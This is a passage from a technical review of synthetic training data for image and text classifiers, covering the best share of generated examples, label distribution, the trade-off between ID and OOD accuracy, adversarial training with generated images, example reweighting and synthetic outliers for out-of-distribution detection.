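On CIFAR-10, this bound was 0.77 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator whose images tend to be blurry, and 0.03 for the best of the other three. With one generated image for each real one (s = 0.5), ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4% with the VAE's images and to 94.4% with the better ones. Generators with a larger bound tended to help less on five of the six datasets. Kua and Song warn that the bounds and the accuracy gains share some test errors, which may explain part of this pattern.

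### The same images, different classifiers

Kua and Song varied the number of generated images from 0.2 to 8 per real one, so s ran from 0.17 to 0.89. On CIFAR-100, the network ConvNeXt-V2 scored 41.9% with real images only and 66.4% at s = 0.89. With images from the same generator, ResNet-18 went from 76.7% to 76.3%. A strong classifier has less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. On a set of skin-lesion images, the classifier that started higher was the one that gained: at s = 0.89, ResNet-18 improved by 4.5 points, while a vision transformer that started slightly lower lost 2.0.

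The 24-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the synthetic images. Each network made a fixed number of passes over its data, so at s = 0.89 it took about nine times as many training steps as with real images alone. When Kua and Song added the same number of transformed real images (crops, flips and similar changes) instead of synthetic ones, they got most of the largest gains without a generator.

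Generated images helped ResNet-18 when real ones were scarce. With a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images, adding an equal number of generated ones raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%, whereas adding generated images to the full set lowered it by 0.8 points. Accuracy rose with the smaller set even though the generator had also trained on only that fifth and matched the real images less well, with a bound of 0.31 instead of 0.08. Transformed real images did about as well, at 55.6%.

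### How labels change the best share

Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026), in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, trained a network to count the branches on photographed canola plants. They had 400 real training images and a plant growth simulation that could generate any number of extra images with exact branch counts. They tried every ratio from zero to 29 synthetic images per real one, and measured the average error, in branches, on 288 held-out photographs.

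The error was 1.069 with real images only. It was lowest, at 0.988, with seven synthetic images per real one (s = 0.875), and stayed at or below 1.017 up to 18 per real one (s = 0.947). Beyond about 22 (s = 0.957), the error was higher than with no synthetic images. The 0.988 is slightly optimistic because it is the best of thirty results on the test set.

That limit of 22 applied to the particular mix of branch counts that the simulation happened to produce. Darvishpour and colleagues then fixed the ratio at 45 synthetic images per real one (s = 0.978) and changed the mix. When every count from 1 to 40 was equally common, the error was 1.700. Moving the mix 90% of the way toward the real one reduced the error to 0.927, and smoothing the real mix, so that neighbouring counts had more similar frequencies, gave 0.912. A share that had been harmful now gave a lower error than any in the first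 sweep. The share still mattered, because raising it to 90 synthetic images per real one with the 90% mix increased the error to 1.211.

This is label shift, so importance weights could correct it without choosing a new set of images.

The gains from matching labels may be somewhat overstated, because Darvishpour and colleagues calculated the real mix from all 788 photographs, including the test set. Two experiments with the unsmoothed real mix gave errors of 0.942 and 0.955, so the difference between 0.927 and 0.912 is too small to favour smoothing.

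### Variety at a fixed share

Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, kept the share of synthetic images fixed and changed what the images showed. They studied object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects and names them. Each image in a training batch was synthetic with probability 0.5, so s was 0.5 however many synthetic images they made. Performance kept improving as they increased the supply to ten synthetic images per real one.

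The researchers steered a diffusion model with prompts, which were captions of real images, and layouts, which were maps of the edges in real images. Prompts left the arrangement of objects to the generator, while layouts fixed it. When both came from the few real training images, prompts alone usually worked better than prompts with layouts, probably because the layouts kept repeating the same scenes. When both came from a larger pool of real images, adding layouts worked better. Using both then raised mean average precision, a standard detection score, by 34% on average over real data alone, and by 84% with the smallest real training sets.

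The larger pool is also the main problem with the comparison. A developer who can trace edges from thousands of extra real images may do better by labelling those images and training on them directly. Trabucco and colleagues present this condition as a stand-in for future methods that could invent realistic layouts, so the figures estimate what such methods might achieve.

Adding more synthetic images without more variety eventually stops helping. *AugGen* (2025), a paper on face recognition, reports that performance first rose and then fell as the number of synthetic images per identity increased, and suggests that this happened because repeated samples of the same synthetic identity look too similar. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) makes synthetic versions of only the 30–40% of training images that a network does not learn early. This improved results by up to 2.8% and consistently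 beat making versions of every image. It can also save a lot of computation, because diffusion-based methods often enlarge a dataset 10 to 30 times, which at equal weights means a synthetic share of 0.90 to 0.97.

### Edited sentences and filtered data

EDA makes extra training sentences by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. It keeps the original label even when an edit, such as deleting "not", makes that label wrong.

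Gokhale and colleagues compared EDA with two alternatives on two language tasks. In inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. EDA doubled the training set, so s was 0.5. The first alternative added real data from other collections. The second kept only a tenth of the original data, discarding the examples that were easiest for simple models, because these are the most likely to reward shortcuts.

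They tested each model on ID data, OOD collections, and adversarial versions of the ID test inputs, made with six automatic methods for altering words or characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Inference, ID | Inference, OOD | Inference, adversarial | Questions, ID | Questions, OOD | Questions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
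| Original and edited copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
| Original and other real data | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Hardest tenth of original | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Real data from other collections raised OOD accuracy on questions by almost ten points, while edited copies lowered it slightly. Unlike shuffling the words of a question, the other collections add new subjects and styles of passage.

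Filtering gave the best OOD score on inference and by far the worst on questions. The gain on inference came almost entirely from HANS, a test designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. HANS supplies three of the ten inference OOD scores, and filtering raised them by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points. The average of the other seven barely changed. On digits, filtering did worse out of distribution than keeping a random sample of the same size, so the damage there was not just from having less data.

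The adversarial results also vary between tests in ways the averages don't show. Training on edited copies raised the inference average by only 0.3 points, but accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one kind of word replacement and fell by 3.6 points on character swaps. One of the six tests used EDA, which gives a model trained on EDA an advantage.

### The sweeps side by side

The table converts each study's own ratio to s. Changes are relative to training on the original data alone and are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

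| Source and task | s | ID change | OOD change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darvishpour and colleagues, simulation's own labels | 0.875 | error falls from 1.069 to 0.988 | not measured |
| Same | above 0.957 | error above 1.069 | not measured |
| Same, smoothed real labels | 0.978 | error falls from 1.069 to 0.912 | not measured |
| Kua and Song, CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.89 | +24.5 | not measured |
| Same, ResNet-18 | 0.89 | −0.4 | not measured |
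| Trabucco and colleagues, layouts from extra real images | 0.50 | +34% (relative) | not measured |
| Shidani and colleagues, brain scans | 0.20 to 0.89 | loss lowest near s = 0.67 | clean synthetic scans helped, in a separate experiment |
| Gokhale and colleagues, inference | 0.50 | −2.4 | +1.4 |
| Same, questions | 0.50 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

Most of these experiments measured only ID performance, so they can show how large the synthetic share can be before ID performance drops, but not whether the same share would help with fog or a different camera. The highest share that does no harm also varies widely, from below 0.5 for edited sentences in the inference task to 0.978 for simulated plants with well-chosen labels.

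### Classes that lose while the average gains

Synthetic data can easily raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes, because a generator may generate some classes better than others. If nine classes of equal size each gain one point and a tenth loses five, the average still rises by 0.4 points. In Shidani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the effect of synthetic images appeared to differ from class to class, although the class-level results were noisy, with about 50 real training images per class. They recommend checking the generator's quality for each class.

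In the detection experiments, the classes that were hardest for a model trained on real images improved the most. Trabucco and colleagues report improvements of 50% for hard classes and 13% for easy ones. If these percentages are relative, like their main results, the absolute gains may differ less. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 is a 50% improvement and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is about 13%, but both are gains of 0.10.

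A drop in overall accuracy can also hide an improvement on rare classes. In the skin-lesion data, one diagnosis accounts for 67% of the test images, so a classifier that always gives that diagnosis is right 67% of the time. Kua and Song generated equal numbers of images for all seven diagnoses, which at s = 0.89 reduced the common one to about 20% of the training mix. The transformer could therefore have lost two points overall while getting better at rare diagnoses, which have little effect on overall accuracy. The new mix can't be the only cause of the loss, because adding transformed real images in the same proportions raised the transformer's accuracy by 0.8 points.

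Adding more synthetic images for rare labels can also increase error. When Darvishpour and colleagues required at least 10 synthetic images for every branch count, the error was 0.993. Requiring at least 100 raised it to 1.109, which was higher than the error from using real images alone.

### Softening the label

When a distortion makes an example's correct label doubtful, a developer can lower the example's weight or make its label less certain. An ordinary label assigns a probability of 1 to one class. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes AutoLabel, which lowers that probability the more the distorted image differs from the original.

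AutoLabel sorts the distorted images into groups by type and strength of distortion, and begins with ordinary labels. After each pass through the training data, it does the following for every group:

1. It distorts a set of held-out ordinary images in the same way.
2. It compares the model's average confidence on them with its accuracy, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across different levels of confidence.
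3. It changes the probability that the training label gives to the original class:

   new probability = old probability − α · ECE · sign(confidence − accuracy)

4. It keeps the result between the model's accuracy on that group and 1, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

α is a step size. Suppose a model is 80% confident but 60% accurate on strongly rotated images, with an ECE of 0.20. With α = 0.01, the value used in one CIFAR-100 experiment, the label's probability falls from 1 to 0.998. If the gap stayed the same for 100 passes, the probability would fall to 0.80.

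Softening a label has a different effect from lowering an example's weight. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, training pushes up the labelled class's score in proportion to w(y − p), where w is the weight, y is the probability the label gives that class, and p is the probability the model gives it. With w = 0.1 and y = 1, the push is weak but continues until p reaches 1. With w = 1 and y = 0.8, the push stops when p reaches 0.8 and reverses above that. In a network that can fit every training example, a soft label should therefore still limit the model's confidence, while a small weight may only delay the fit.

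When Qin and colleagues trained networks on increasingly distorted images with ordinary labels, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped. It did not drop in the same way with AutoLabel. The next table gives results, in percentages, for RandAug, which applies a random distortion to each training image. Label smoothing softens all labels by the same amount. The test corruptions differed in type from the training distortions.

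| Labels | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 63.0 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.2 | 63.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| AutoLabel | 82.7 | 64.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

Accuracy improved modestly on both clean and corrupted images, and calibration error on corrupted images fell by more than half. On ImageNet, clean accuracy stayed at 76.9% and corrupted accuracy rose from 43.4% to 43.9%. Qin and colleagues did not directly test whether AutoLabel works better than lower weights.

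The method needs a measure of distance from the original, such as the angle of a rotation, but a scene generated from a prompt may not have an original. It also assumes the first label is still the best guess, so it can't correct a husky labelled "wolf".

### Whether ID and OOD accuracy must conflict

Several large comparisons suggest that developers can mostly ignore the conflict. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that rescaled OOD accuracy rose almost linearly with rescaled ID accuracy. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned models on a wide range of datasets and found that ID and OOD accuracy sometimes rose together and sometimes had no clear relation, but they never found that one fell as the other rose. They advised practitioners who want OOD robustness to focus on reducing ID error.

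Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (NeurIPS 2023) that such studies missed the inverse cases because of how they chose their models. The team used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, whose OOD test images come from a hospital absent from training. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each, for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly all of the networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

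They also trained 24,000 last layers with an extra loss term that made the layers rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of accuracies. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

Two common choices can hide this inverse pattern: recording only the final models and selecting models by ID accuracy. Suppose that longer training raises one network's ID accuracy from 94% to 96% while its OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and that a second network makes the same ID gain while its OOD accuracy falls from 66% to 62%. If a study records only the final models, both networks have 96% ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, so the two measures appear unrelated. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Selecting models by ID accuracy has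 a similar effect because it excludes those with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including one where a model classifies scientific abstracts from later years by subject. They don't claim to know how common such cases are, and their most detailed evidence comes from retraining the last layers of networks on one dataset.

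The two sides disagree more about how often the mechanism matters than about the mechanism itself. Under a mild shift, the features that work on ID data mostly still work, so a model that does better on ID data also does better on OOD data. Under a severe shift, some of those features lead to wrong predictions, and relying on them more raises ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite the language results of Gokhale and colleagues as an example of this inverse pattern. In natural language inference, training on the filtered data gave the lowest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy, but in question answering the two mostly rose and fell together. The inverse pattern in inference depends on HANS, which was designed to be a severe shift.

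A correlation across models also isn't enough to predict what will happen when one developer changes s. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, a study of small shares would find that the errors for real and shifted data fall together, while a study of large shares would find that one falls as the other rises.

New information can ease the conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. RandConv and AutoLabel each raised accuracy on both clean and shifted images in their tests. On Camelyon17, methods that build in more knowledge of tissue images have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues reached.

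## Adversarial examples and generated images in adversarial training

The conflict between ID accuracy and robustness is especially clear for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly but only 0.8% of attacked ones. Adversarial training of the same architecture raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%.

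### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks the model's own training images. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It sets a limit on how far any pixel may change. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the pixel range, which people can barely see.
2. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, without going over the limit. It usually repeats this ten times.
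3. It trains the model on the altered image with the original label.

MMEL's adversary chose weights to make the loss large, whereas the adversary in adversarial training changes the images themselves. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step search for these changes takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

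A common variant, TRADES, keeps the clean image in the objective as well:

loss = clean loss + β · (disagreement between the predictions on the clean and altered images)

When Wang and colleagues raised β, the weight on robustness, from 2 to 5, clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 62.3% to 63.4%. Raising β to 8 reduced clean accuracy to 90.3% without improving robustness further.

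### How a correct example can raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that adversarial training can lower accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, the model can represent it, and every label is correct. Earlier explanations assumed that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, or that the model was too simple to represent one.

Suppose inputs have three features and the true rule is y = 4x₁ + 0x₂ + 4x₃, with no noise. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 4. Many rules fit this example exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Here its coefficients are (0, 0, 4).

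Adding (1, 1, −1) to any input leaves its true label unchanged, because 4 + 0 − 4 = 0. Adding it to the training example gives (1, 1, 0), also with label 4. To fit both examples, the first two coefficients must sum to 4. The minimum-norm solution splits this equally, giving (2, 2, 4). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value of 4, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 2.

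Whether the new example raises or lowers the error depends on how much each feature varies in real inputs. If the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₂² is 5, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error rises from 4² × 1 = 16 to 2² × 1 + 2² × 5 = 24. If both averages are 1, it falls from 16 to 8. Giving the new example a smaller weight would not help, because the minimum-norm solution fits both examples exactly at any positive weight.

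For noiseless linear regression in general, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that

error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The vector v is the part of the true rule that can be learned only from the extra examples, and w is the part that can't be learned even with them. The matrix Σ holds the average squares and products of the features. In the example, v is (2, 2, 0) and w is (2, −2, 0). The first term, which is never negative, is 24, and the second is −32, so the error rises by 8.

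The error can't rise if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the examples together determine the whole rule. For instance, adding (1, −1, 0) with its correct label of 4 would bring the error in the example to zero. The harm therefore comes from having too few examples to determine the rule. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training did shrink as the training set grew.

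### What robust self-training repairs

Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to reduce this harm. It first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model on both sets, with one loss on the clean inputs and another on their perturbed versions. The clean loss keeps the second model's predictions close to the first model's on realistic inputs.

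In the linear example, the method selects from the rules that fit the training example and are unaffected by the perturbation. It picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from the ordinary model's. Since x₂ varies more than x₁, a large coefficient on x₂ would change those predictions a lot, so most of the 4 goes to x₁. The table compares the three solutions. The worst-case column assumes that an attacker adds (1, 1, −1) whenever that increases the error, and that inputs are normally distributed with mean zero.

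| Training | Coefficients | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 4) | 16 | 38 |
| Original and perturbed example | (2, 2, 4) | 24 | 24 |
| Robust self-training | (3.33, 0.67, 4) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a model trained by robust self-training never has a larger ordinary error than the model that supplied the labels. Its worst-case error also equals its ordinary error, and worst-case error cannot be lower than that.

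The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled real images from the web. The table gives percentage accuracy under a gradient-based attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
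| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and improved robustness. But clean accuracy was still lower than with ordinary training, so the guarantee for linear models did not fully hold for the network. It did hold for small rotations and shifts of the image, a milder perturbation, where clean accuracy was 95.8% with robust self-training and 94.6% with ordinary training.

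### Generated images and two departures from real data

A developer without extra real images can use generated ones instead. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained image generators on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used the generated images in place of the unlabelled photographs.

These training images differ from real data in two ways. The generator imitates the real distribution imperfectly, and adversarial training then deliberately perturbs each image. In this section, the synthetic share s includes only generated images, so at s = 0.7 the other 30% are real images, which the attack also alters.

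A model can learn to resist attacks on generated images without learning to resist them on real ones. In DeepMind's *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, models trained only on images from BigGAN, an older generator, had robust accuracy 51.6 points lower on real test images than on new BigGAN images. With DDPM, an early diffusion model, the gap was 5.7 points.

Generators have improved since then, but *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that neural networks can still easily tell real images from generated ones. As a stress test, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, a failure that validation on synthetic images alone would miss. However, for models trained normally on synthetic images, the error on synthetic test images roughly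 indicated the error on real ones.

Generated images also need labels. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used an ordinary classifier with 95.7% accuracy to label the DDPM images, and the final network reached 60.7% robust accuracy. With a 74.5% accurate labeller, the same architecture reached 58.2%, compared with 54.4% without generated images. In this case, generated images therefore helped adversarial training despite many labelling errors.

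### The best share of generated images

Rebuffi and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images in each batch, using a pool of one million images from each generator. The follow-up added two more generators, including a very crude one that fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the pixels of each class and produced coloured blurs. For each generator, the table gives the best robust accuracy and the largest gain in clean accuracy, which may occur at different mixes. FID is a standard distance between the features of generated and real images, so lower is better.

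| Generator | FID | Best robust accuracy (%) | Largest clean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.4 | |
| Gaussian blurs | 117.6 | 55.4 | not stated |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5 | none |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0 | 1.3 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7 | 2.1 |

The best share of generated images depended on the generator. For the blurs it was s = 0.2, and robustness fell below the baseline when they made up more than half of each batch. Their gain of 0.9 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.4 across repeated runs of the baseline. With DDPM, even training on generated images alone gave better robustness than training on real images alone.

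FID does not fully predict which generator improves robustness most. StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than DDPM and a larger gain in clean accuracy, but DDPM improved robustness more. The DeepMind team suggests that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training images, so its output added less new information.

Part of the gain is available without a generator. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 57.5% robust accuracy with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image onto another, but only when they also averaged the network's parameters during training. Adding CutMix to the DDPM images did not improve robustness on this network, though it raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 87.3%.

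Rebuffi and colleagues used three real images for every seven generated ones (s = 0.7) as their default, and this became a common choice. Wang and colleagues later tested the ratio with a better diffusion model, EDM. With one million generated images, s = 0.7 was best for both clean and robust accuracy. With five million, s = 0.8 did better than 0.7 in all three training set-ups, but only by 0.05 to 0.2 points of robust accuracy, so the exact share of generated images matters little in this range.

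Image quality made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues degraded the generated images by running EDM for five steps instead of 20, which raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5. At s = 0.7, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8% and clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.9%.

These ratios come mainly from CIFAR-10 and may not hold for other datasets. For ImageNet, the DeepMind team used s = 0.2 with five million DDPM images. A large network's robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.3%, and its clean accuracy barely changed. A smaller network gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

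### Why more images help at the same share

Adversarial training has a problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images eventually falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wang and colleagues held s at 0.7 and changed only the number of generated images in the pool. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent at the point with the best validation result and at the end of training.

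| Generated images | At best validation result | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| 200,000 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

With generated images fixed at 70% of every batch, each image in the smallest generated pool counts 2.3 times as much as a real image. This falls to about 12% as much in the pool of one million and about 0.2% in the largest. The larger the pool, the less chance the network has to memorise any one generated image.

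Beyond 500,000 images, the gains were small unless training ran longer or the network was larger. With 20 million images and s = 0.8, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 passes lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%.

### Weighting individual examples

Some images are easier to attack than others, so several methods give more weight to images near the classifier's decision boundary. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) counts the attack steps κ needed to fool the classifier and sets

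w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))

where λ and K are settings. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that fails after two steps gets a weight of almost 1, one that fails after five gets 0.5, and one that survives until the eighth gets 0.0025.

Two other methods, MAIL and WMMR, give more weight to images with a smaller probability margin, which is the classifier's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for a wrong one.

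Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, found that a single margin leaves out useful information, because an attack often pushes an image into a class other than the runner-up. Their method, BiLAW, uses the margins against all classes, which a small network turns into a weight. This network learns alongside the classifier by the one-step validation method described earlier, except that both the training and validation images are attacked. The validation set was 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images. The next table gives results in per cent for the larger of two networks. PGD is a single gradient-based attack of the kind used in training, while AutoAttack combines four different attacks.

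| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, equal weights | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 84.7 | 56.8 | 43.4 |
| WMMR | 80.6 | 49.5 | 40.6 |
| MAIL | 83.2 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES, equal weights | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

GAIRAT seems to raise robustness by 4.8 points under PGD but lowers it by 4.6 under AutoAttack. Holtz and colleagues explain that its weights depend on the path that one attack takes. If that attack fails on an image, the image gets almost no weight, even if a different attack would easily fool the classifier. On CIFAR-100, adding GAIRAT to TRADES likewise raised PGD accuracy from 30.9% to 32.7% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 26.9% to 23.4%.

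BiLAW's advantage over equal weights also shrinks under the stronger test, from 9.8 points under PGD to 2.4 under AutoAttack on the smaller network. On the larger network, BiLAW combined with TRADES beat TRADES alone by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this is weak evidence of better robustness. The 4.0-point gain in clean accuracy is more convincing.

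Geometry-based weights also add little when a developer has plenty of extra data. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under strong attacks. GAIRAT, which uses these weights, has 89.36% clean accuracy and 59.64% robust accuracy when trained with extra data, compared with 89.69% and 59.53% for an earlier method with the same architecture, also trained with extra data. GAIRAT's entry also uses a slightly smaller limit on the attack, so its 0.11-point lead in robust accuracy is very weak evidence of an improvement.

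The evidence for adding generated images to the training data is much stronger than the evidence for weighting individual images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding one million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9 points and also raised clean accuracy.

### Clean and robust accuracy since 2024

Recent work has mostly kept Wang and colleagues' recipe and changed the scale, the generator or the network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on images from seven generator settings, with up to 100 million generated images each. They fitted the resulting losses with the formula

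loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the generator. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, so poor images set a limit that adding more of them can't remove.

The quality of the generated images also affects how to divide computing power between a larger network and more images. With ten times the computing power, a developer using the worst generator should make the network about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as many images. With a good generator, the network should be about 3.6 times larger, with about 2.7 times as many images.

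Their best model used 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the previous record. However, they predicted that robustness would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used the diffusion model's features as well as its generated images. They added a loss term that aligns the classifier's internal features for an attacked image with the diffusion model's features for the same image. The table shows their results for vision transformers, in per cent.

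| Data set and limit | Generated images | Clean / AutoAttack | Clean / AutoAttack, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 million | 94.4 / 71.3 | 95.1 / 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 1 million | 68.5 / 36.5 | 70.0 / 37.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | none | 73.8 / 51.6 | 76.2 / 53.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 million | 74.7 / 54.9 | 76.9 / 55.5 |

On ImageNet, generated images alone added 3.3 points of robust accuracy and 0.9 points of clean accuracy. Alignment alone helped clean accuracy more, adding 2.5 points, along with 1.3 points of robust accuracy. A developer who has already trained a diffusion model can therefore use it to gain clean accuracy without changing s. Huang and colleagues also suggest that realism may not be the main reason generated images help, since they tend to be easier to classify than real ones.

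All these robust accuracies apply to the type of attack used in training. Wang and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 model, trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, scored 69.8% against attacks that limit the overall size of the change. Their model trained against the second type scored 84.9% on it.

### When the attack changes the right label

In their analysis, Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a perturbation never changes the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by showing people the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, one picture of a horse had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". This would explain why they expect the accuracy of both people and models to level off near 90%.

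More data can't remove this part of the conflict, because a model that gives the original label to such an image is wrong by human standards. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses the same limit of 8/255, so some of its training images probably have wrong labels too.

Softer labels may limit the damage from mislabelled images. Wang and colleagues took 10% of each label's probability and spread it evenly over the classes, which raised clean accuracy from 90.4% to 91.1% and AutoAttack accuracy from 62.8% to 63.4%. Spreading 40% instead removed almost all of the gain in AutoAttack accuracy. They did not test whether softer labels helped by reducing the effect of mislabelled images.

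## Synthetic outliers that belong to no known class

A picture of a sofa belongs to none of an animal classifier's classes. Outlier exposure trains the model to flag such inputs by giving them low confidence or a separate "unknown" label. Spreading a little of a label's probability over the other classes makes sense in a different case, such as when an adversarially altered picture of a horse still looks mostly like a horse. Training on a foggy picture of a dog that keeps its label also differs from outlier exposure, because it teaches the model to classify unfamiliar inputs rather than flag them.

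### The outlier-exposure loss

The objective adds a second term to the ordinary one:

total loss = average loss on real examples + α · average loss on outliers

Both terms are averages, so s = α/(1 + α) however many outliers there are.

With the uniform labels that Hendrycks and colleagues used (1/K for every class), a model that gives the classes probabilities p₁ to p_K has this loss on one outlier:

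outlier loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1. A classifier that gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has a loss of 4.15. After training, the developer flags any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold.

A developer can instead add an "unknown" class, give every outlier that label, and use the ordinary classification loss. Or they can freeze the classifier and train a separate detector on its features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. Uniform labels and an extra class can both lower ID accuracy because they change the network that handles the known classes, while a separate detector leaves that network and its ID accuracy unchanged.

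### Outliers made from features

The synthetic outliers that take the least compute to make are points in feature space, which need no generator. An early method, VOS, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and samples from its sparse outer regions. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) argues that this kind of sampling produces too little variety. Its method, HamOS, starts midway between two neighbouring classes and takes partly random steps, favouring points far from the examples of both. It rejects steps that land inside a known class and keeps the points along the way, so the outliers range from mildly to very unusual.

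Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, mix the features of two examples from different classes. In a network trained well past the point of fitting its data, the class centres lie at about the same distance from their common mean, evenly spread around it. A mixture of two centres therefore falls closer to the mean than either. With C classes and a mixing proportion λ, its distance from the mean is

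√(1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1))

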